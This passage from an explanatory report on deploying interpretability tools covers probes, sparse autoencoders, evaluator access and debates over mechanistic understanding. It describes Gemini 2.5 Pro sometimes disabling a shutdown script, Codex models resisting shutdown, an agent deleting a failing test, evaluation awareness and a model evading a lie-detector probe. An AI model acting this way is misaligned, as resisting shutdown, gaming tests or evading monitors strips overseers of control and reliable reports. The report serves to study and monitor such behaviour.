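The team then needs realistic data. Goodfire couldn't see Rakuten's production messages, so it wrote a second synthetic test set that imitated their format and mix of personal and ordinary text. On real messages, the SAE probes performed much better than probes trained directly on activations.

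This surprised the researchers, since most earlier comparisons had favoured plain activation probes. They suggest reasons including a bigger gap between training data and real data, a smaller SAE dictionary than usual, and the large share of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English text alone, the SAE probes were no better than activation probes. A team choosing between the two should test both on its own traffic.

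The cost of each kind of error determines the threshold. Let p be the probability that a token is personal data, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of hiding a harmless word. Flagging is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any token with a probability above 1%.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate for real traffic. Suppose half the tokens in the synthetic training data are personal data, but only 1 in 100 real tokens is. A token that the probe scores at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. Correcting for how rare personal data is in real traffic multiplies those odds by 1/99, giving 1 to 11, or about 8%. The token is still above the 1% threshold, but a team that chose a 50% threshold from the synthetic data would hide many harmless words.

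Before release, the component should run silently on real traffic, as Anthropic's classifier cascade did. A silent run measures the flag rate, the added delay and the disagreements with any existing system. It can't measure how people respond to the component, for example by rewording a blocked message.

After release, the share of traffic that the component flags is easy to track, and a sudden change is a reason to investigate. Missed cases are harder to count. Suppose 1 message in 100 contains personal data and the filter misses 4% of those. Then only about 1 in 2,500 unflagged messages contains personal data, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 random ones will probably find none. Inserting invented names and addresses into a test stream measures the miss rate faster, although the filter may detect invented cases more easily than real ones.

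A team should also decide in advance when to retire the component. A good reason would be that a simpler method now does as well on current traffic, or that rebuilding the component for a new model costs more than it saves. Goodfire's account ends with the deployment, so it doesn't cover drift or retirement, and neither guide has a step for them.

### Getting activations out of a serving system

Activations take up far more room than text. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, stored at 2 bytes each:

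8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kilobytes per token per layer

1,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 16 gigabytes for a million-token input at one layer

Saving the activations from every layer of an 80-layer model would take about 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens of text. The text itself, at roughly four characters per token, takes about 4 megabytes. Storage on this scale is why training probes for Gemini on very long inputs was so expensive.

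A live probe doesn't need to store activations. It can score each one on the chip that computed it, then discard it. Kramár and colleagues point out that this works even for attention probes, which seem to need every token at once because they calculate a weighted average. The probe can keep two running totals for each head and update them after every token:

N ← N + exp(q·y)(v·y)

D ← D + exp(q·y)

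The current score for that head is N / D. A probe with ten heads therefore has to store only 20 numbers, however long the input is.

When a conversation continues, the model doesn't recompute the residual-stream activations of tokens already in the KV cache, so a probe that starts afresh with each message would miss a harmful request spread over several turns. Engineers can avoid this by saving these totals alongside the cache.

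The arithmetic adds little delay, even with an SAE. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so Rakuten's SAE needs about 134 million multiplications per token (4,096 × 32,768), while the model itself needs about 8 billion. Getting access to the activation is often harder, because serving software merges steps and splits models across chips to run faster. Engineers may have to modify that software before other code can read a particular layer. A filter that must finish before anything else reads the message also adds its whole running time to the user's wait.

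Long texts can also cause errors in a probe, because activations tend to grow in size as the input gets longer. Goodfire tested its probes on 128-token sections that overlapped by 32 tokens. Short sections limit the growth, and the overlap makes it more likely that an address near a boundary appears whole in one section.

After an incident, investigators may want activations from months earlier. Saving the text and rerunning the model on it takes much less storage than saving the activations, but it works only if the developer has also kept the exact weights, the full input (including hidden instructions) and any steering settings.

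### Why a probe belongs to one set of weights

The position of a number in an activation has no fixed meaning. In the two-number model of anger, a developer could swap the first and second numbers everywhere and rearrange the weights to match, and the model would give exactly the same outputs. But the prompt with the activation (1.5, 0.4) would now have (0.4, 1.5). Its score along the old direction (1, 0) would fall from 1.5 to 0.4, below the threshold of 1, so the probe would miss it.

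Two models trained separately from random starting weights need not arrange their activations in the same way, so a probe built for one is useless on the other without a mapping between them. A probe is more likely to keep working on an updated version of the same model, because training continues from the old weights. The closest measurements of transfer are encouraging but limited. Anthropic's SAE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked across checkpoints, and entity-recognition directions carried over from a base model to its chat version.

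Neither result includes error rates for a production probe before and after an update. Small changes can also matter, since fine-tuning sometimes largely undid steering built into the weights while barely altering the edit itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that current methods for finding mechanisms often fail to generalise across prompts, tasks or models.

Compression also changes activations. Quantization, the most common form, stores each weight with fewer bits, which slightly alters everything the model computes. Some layers are much more sensitive to this than others, and Zhang and colleagues describe methods that find those layers and give them more bits. A probe on a heavily compressed layer may therefore degrade more than a probe a few layers away.

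Even a small, uniform shift in scores can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.58. The probe wrongly flags about 0.5% of them. If compression raises every score by 0.2, it flags almost 0.9%, which adds nearly 4,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The probe still ranks messages in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change, and a team tracking only AUROC wouldn't notice the problem.

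After a model update, the team can start its check by running a fixed set of labelled texts through the new version. If the probe still ranks the texts as well as before but its scores have shifted, resetting the threshold is enough. If the ranking has become worse, the team needs to retrain the probe. The labelled texts are therefore more useful in the long run than the probe, because the team can use them to compute new activations for any later model. When retraining, the team can also try several random starting points. Kramár and colleagues tried 100 for each probe and kept the best, though this typically helped much less than choosing a better design.

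Replacing an SAE takes more work because it requires a large sample of activations and new labels for the features. A steering direction needs new tests of its intended effect and its side effects.

A sidecar avoids most of this. Rakuten can replace the model that answers users without changing the filter, because the probes depend only on the sidecar's weights. But a sidecar detects only what is in the text. It can find an address in a message, but it can't detect whether the main model represents a situation as a test.

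### Tools and automated agents

Researchers who work on open models can use existing tools. NNsight is a Python library for reading or replacing a model's activations at a chosen layer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight experiments on shared hardware that hosts large open models, so a university group can study a model too big for its own computers. These tools suit research better than live filtering, which needs code inside the serving system. Anyone can also download trained NLAs for some open models, which saves the compute needed to train them, but each NLA works only with the model it was trained on.

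Companies can also buy such tools. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* cover a commercial platform with software, APIs and support. According to Orgad and colleagues, people outside the field often lack the knowledge of model internals and specialised libraries that interpretability methods require, so they rarely adopt these methods when something simpler is available. A commercial platform may help with this barrier.

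Automated agents now label training data, search for probe designs and investigate models with interpretability tools, but people still have to set the task up carefully. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs, it closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. They usually ran a small search, checked the results against measures it wasn't optimising, and found out why those measures lagged behind before running a larger search. They describe the overhead of building and refining the test environment as large.

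### Who can see inside

Orgad and colleagues point out that concern about the most powerful models motivates much interpretability research, but those models are often proprietary, so outsiders can't get the weights they need to apply its methods.

Outside evaluators have mostly had less access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. This is much more than a customer gets, but a chain of thought is text, and running a probe requires the model's activations.

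When evaluators get access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Testing that checkpoint could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who wants to follow a feature through training, or find out when a model began to recognise tests, needs the earlier checkpoints too.

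On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Depending on the assessment, assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details of their own agreements.

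| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
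| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published as the work progresses |

Goodfire's role is most directly concerned with interpretability. Its researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse the models with Goodfire's own platform. OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for the findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

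Under the published terms, Apollo Research can explain publicly how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and can say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees said. In describing Goodfire's role, OpenAI promises "learnings and findings" but no public verdict on the models.

Goodfire's business ties are another reason to read its findings as a supplier's diagnosis rather than an independent audit. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which is backed by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand the security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable without the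 deal. However, OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow. Only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

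In interpretability work, talking to staff can matter as much as examining the weights. An assessor who finds that a feature rose sharply at one checkpoint still needs to know what changed in training that week, and an engineer may be able to tell them in a minute.

Fully open models avoid the need to negotiate. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models' weights, training data and code, says Goodfire used its materials to predict how training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire then traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Other researchers can repeat that work on the same model and data, which they can't do with a finding about an unreleased OpenAI checkpoint.

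## What limits use at scale

Developers with full access to a model's weights and training data still can't explain most of what the model computes, and often can't check the explanations they have. Many interpretability methods come from experiments on short prompts, whereas production models now work through long tasks as agents. Researchers largely agree that these problems exist, but disagree about whether to work around them, solve them or stop looking for mechanistic explanations.

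### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x leaves an error e:

x = x̂ + e

If a sparse autoencoder's features captured everything the model uses, researchers could replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the model would work as well as before. OpenAI researchers tried this on GPT-4 in 2024, using a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

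Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that the SAE reconstruction error is only noise from overlapping features, which would matter less. They doubt it because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones missed. They also see no sign that the error is going away.

Larger SAEs are expensive, too. For activations of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary of 65,536 features, the two weight matrices hold

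2 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million weights

For an 8-billion-parameter model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 524,288 features, the top of the usual range, has about 4.3 billion weights. Covering all 32 of the model's layers would take about 137 billion weights, 17 times as many as the model itself has. To train Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind used more than 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3 and stored over 20 petabytes of activations.

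The features an SAE does find can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues list several known faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when training restarts from different random weights. Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring. Suppose one feature activates on violent text, but a narrower feature activates in its place whenever the text mentions a stabbing. The general feature's label still looks right, because everything that activates it is violent, but a filter that relied on it would miss every stabbing.

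### The test against plain probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on prompts that included some kinds of jailbreak, then tested them on other kinds. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses every number in the activation.

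The plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The researchers also trained a plain probe on x̂ instead of x. It did worse on the new jailbreaks too, so the SAE seems to have discarded information that the probe needed. In the two-number example, if the SAE reconstructs (1.5, 0.4) as (1.5, 0), a probe that depends on the second number can no longer use it. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

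Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered 113 classification datasets rather than one task. They chose conditions where SAEs might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat the standard methods on some datasets. But when the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the standard methods didn't reliably improve results.

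The researchers also found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could expose mislabelled data and accidental correlations, but then found that simpler methods could do so about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, describes this as a repeated pattern in which early gains vanished once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. It also reports that better reconstruction hadn't brought better results on practical tasks. This makes it hard to choose between SAEs, because their developers usually measure reconstruction.

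Newer evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is mixed. SAE probes beat plain ones on Rakuten's real messages, but not on the English ones alone, and plain probes were better at judging an agent's actions before it used a tool. Better feature selection has raised SAE scores on AxBench. SAEs have done best at finding things nobody had specified, such as the rise of the "fake or suspicious content" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in that case, Smith and colleagues report that a direction from a single pair of prompts was the best way to suppress evaluation awareness afterwards. They advise using SAEs to look for the unexpected and, once there is something definite to study, building a dataset for it.

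### Explanations without an answer key

A probe for personal data is easy to check because people can read the message and see whether it contains an address. Researchers have no equally direct way to check an explanation like "this feature represents an intention to deceive." They can see what activates the feature and what happens when they change it, but more than one explanation may fit both results.

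In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao describes two stricter tests of explanations. One replaces a feature's real activations with those its explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. The other, causal scrubbing, tests a proposed circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. If the explanation is complete, performance won't drop. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of this sort, so researchers use weaker ones.

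Even tiny networks are hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on an algorithmic task. Hilton's group, the Alignment Research Center, believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. A model with 8 billion parameters is 250 million times the size of the largest one the group believes it understands.

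The hidden-objective test had a known correct answer because researchers had planted the fault. But a planted fault may leave traces that a natural one wouldn't, so Smith and colleagues hold work on artificial models to a higher standard.

Some researchers argue that an explanation becomes more trustworthy when it is used to make predictions that could fail. Their example didn't involve activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal when a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. From its written reasoning, the researchers suspected that the instructions hadn't made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They predicted that an explicit instruction to put shutdown first would fix the behaviour. When they added one, Gemini complied every time.

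This is good evidence about Gemini in that setting, and it took much less work than tracing a circuit. The evidence doesn't extend to other models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Some of the largest hopes for interpretability depend on showing that something is absent from a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and to establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Blocking all jailbreaks requires knowing that no jailbreak mechanism has been missed, which an experiment that finds one mechanism doesn't show.

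How reassuring an empty search is depends on how often the search would have found a fault that was there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The auditor uses a method that finds such objectives 12% of the time, the lower figure for NLA-equipped agents in the hidden-objective test, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining probability is

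(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9) ≈ 8.9%

The search has barely changed the probability that the model has a hidden objective. If a method that finds 90% of hidden objectives had found nothing, the probability would fall to about 1.1%. But researchers measure the detection rate on faults they planted themselves, so they can't measure it for a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

A fault could escape notice in several ways. The best NLAs leave at least 20% of the variation in activations unexplained, so a mechanism responsible for only 0.1% of the variation could fall entirely within the unexplained part. A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger doesn't show up in the activations when the trigger is absent. Backup heads can also hide the effect of disabling a faulty component.

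A commenter on Gao's essay goes further, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. That would mean accounting for all of the model's detail, which the commenter considers unattainable.

The usual reply is that safety work doesn't need certainty. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as saying he saw no realistic way to understand enough for robust guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises the alternative as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. This standard is reasonable for behaviour that recurs, since an auditor who misses it once will get another chance to catch it, but it is weaker against a mechanism that is always in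 the 10% missed.

### From one token to a long agent run

Researchers can use a patching experiment on the Eiffel Tower prompt to study why the model produced one word. But when an agent deletes a failing test after three hours of work, the cause may be an instruction or tool result that it misinterpreted tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

The number of possible causes grows with the length of the transcript. In a 40-layer model, a 100,000-token transcript produces 4 million activations to patch. Models also choose their tokens partly at random, so comparing one run before a change with one run after it reveals very little. Suppose an agent deletes a test in 20% of runs, and suppressing some feature cuts that to 10%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 runs with the feature suppressed and 200 without, each lasting hours. Tools complicate the comparison further, because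 one changed command leads to a different response from the computer, and after that the two transcripts no longer line up.

Smith and colleagues name sampling, repeated turns and tool use among their reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.

Finding the few moments that decide how a run goes can make the problem smaller. In a project that Smith and colleagues supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token. The two models mostly made similar predictions but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The base model could continue sensibly once it was given the "Wait", but it seemed unable to identify when to go back.

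In one experiment, a base model wrote the answer, a reasoning model determined only when the base model should backtrack, and a steering vector made it do so. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, so some of the structure in long reasoning can be described without explaining every token. However, solving a maths problem is much simpler than working as an agent in someone's codebase.

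Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on turn-averaged SAEs, which describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Averaging would leave researchers much less to read, but it could hide a brief event, much as it hides a short harmful passage from a misuse probe.

### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Smith and colleagues concluded that full reverse-engineering should be one approach among several, and that most interpretability researchers would do more good on other work. They start from a goal, which they call a North Star, that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They then choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is for future models to behave the same whether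 or not they are being tested, the proxy task could be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model.

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complicated ones only when those fail. It says researchers can still follow their curiosity, but should set a limit of perhaps two weeks and then look for a task that confirms what they have found. Its main argument for this is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 improving their reconstruction and sparsity, but says it learned far more from testing them on practical tasks.

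Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail to detect real deception. Smith and colleagues therefore tell researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the proxy task without achieving the goal.

One commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues objects that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, arguing that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers should favour them if they are enough to reduce the risk. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but expects too many people to choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

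### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long focused on breaking models into interpretable parts and explaining how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating activations into text has proven tractable.

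Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand than with disappointment. Models write down less of their reasoning, so monitors need to read activations. Investigators also need to establish what a model represented when it misbehaved. The team still does basic science, but it now also studies model cognition at levels of abstraction above individual components.

Lindsey's team has similar aims to Google DeepMind's but, according to Smith and colleagues, prefers to explore odd behaviour freely and uses measurable tasks mainly to confirm the result. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Setting out to maximise misbehaviour would have ruined the experiment, because researchers could then have picked whichever direction made the model act worst. Smith and colleagues think this approach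 suits a team with early access to new models and unusually good judgement, but are less sure that it suits others.

### The case for full understanding

Gao thinks that ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand models fully, is still viable. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer can easily misunderstand the program. A proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were false. Full understanding would be most useful for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

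Gao also argues that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working on future models. Knowing the reason gives at least some warning.

The main evidence for progress comes from training models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. In 2022, researchers explained a simple grammatical behaviour in a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Their explanation left out the MLPs. Gao reports that sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says that larger, sparser models could be more capable and also have simpler circuits.

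These are new models built to be readable, so the result doesn't show that anyone can read an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and suggests working up from small models. Researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 by first building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small OpenAI model from 2018. They could also connect a sparse model to a small part of a production model's behaviour.

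Hilton argues that the ambitious camp has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It isn't clear how many people this disagreement affects, but *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on the subject full time.

### The claim that neurons are already legible

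Researchers built SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons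 covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, whereas superposition would predict more unrelated concepts per neuron.

The essay describes language model neurons that develop new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think these responses were unrelated.

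In preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of the neurons in the model it studied to be interpretable. The new figures depend on choices such as how many weak activations to count, and Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise.

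If the argument is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons without training a second network or accepting its reconstruction error. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in this work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

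### The sceptical case

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that the field is looking for the wrong kind of explanation. They see large networks as complex systems, like weather or the human brain. Meteorologists predict storms without tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is unrealistic to expect to reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation a person can hold in mind. As evidence, they cite several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including SAEs. In one case, researchers spent months explaining how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, picked the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but the explanation only partly held when the letters changed.

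Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which studies patterns across many neurons that track a concept and uses those patterns to change behaviour. Much of what works in production is top-down, including probes and differences in means. But these methods aren't an obvious replacement for tools that find the unexpected. Commenting on the essay by Smith and colleagues, Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable and criticised the field for deferring to its leading figures.

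### Where they disagree about the facts

Hilton estimates, according to *Media Monitor*, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is far lower than Cammarata's 90% because the two figures measure different things. Cammarata's figure is about whether a person can say what a neuron responds to. Understanding the computation also requires knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer, and why the weights have the values they do.

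Gao's substitution test could show how much of a model's computation the neuron labels capture. Researchers would predict every neuron's activation from its label, replace the real activations with the predictions, and measure how well the model still worked. Even if replacing one layer preserved 95% of the information, replacing all 64 layers of Qwen3-32B would preserve less than 4% if the losses multiplied. A good score would support Cammarata, while a very low score would suggest that much of the computation depends on details the labels leave out.

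Researchers also disagree about where dangerous behaviour would be found. Smith and colleagues think that legible structure in networks accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules also affects performance. The pragmatic programme can succeed if the behaviour that matters depends mostly on the legible structure. Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect the messy part to dominate in a complex system. Planted faults can't settle this because researchers choose how to plant them, so the best evidence will come from investigations of real misconduct by models.

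They also differ on whether partial methods will last. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that every pragmatic method is limited, because acting on a signal can lead the model to hide it. The commenter expects deeper understanding to hold up better, since it would let developers correct a problem at its source. The lie detector experiment shows that a model can evade a simple probe, but there is no comparable test of a fully understood model, because researchers don't yet fully understand any capable model.

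Smith and colleagues consider AGI within two to five years likely enough that they especially value work that would be useful in that period. An approach that starts with an interpretable GPT-1 would probably take longer if people had to do all the work. Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons at large scale, and the commenter who defends Gao also expects to automate much of the work. The time needed for full understanding therefore depends partly on whether agents can judge explanations as well as they can produce them.
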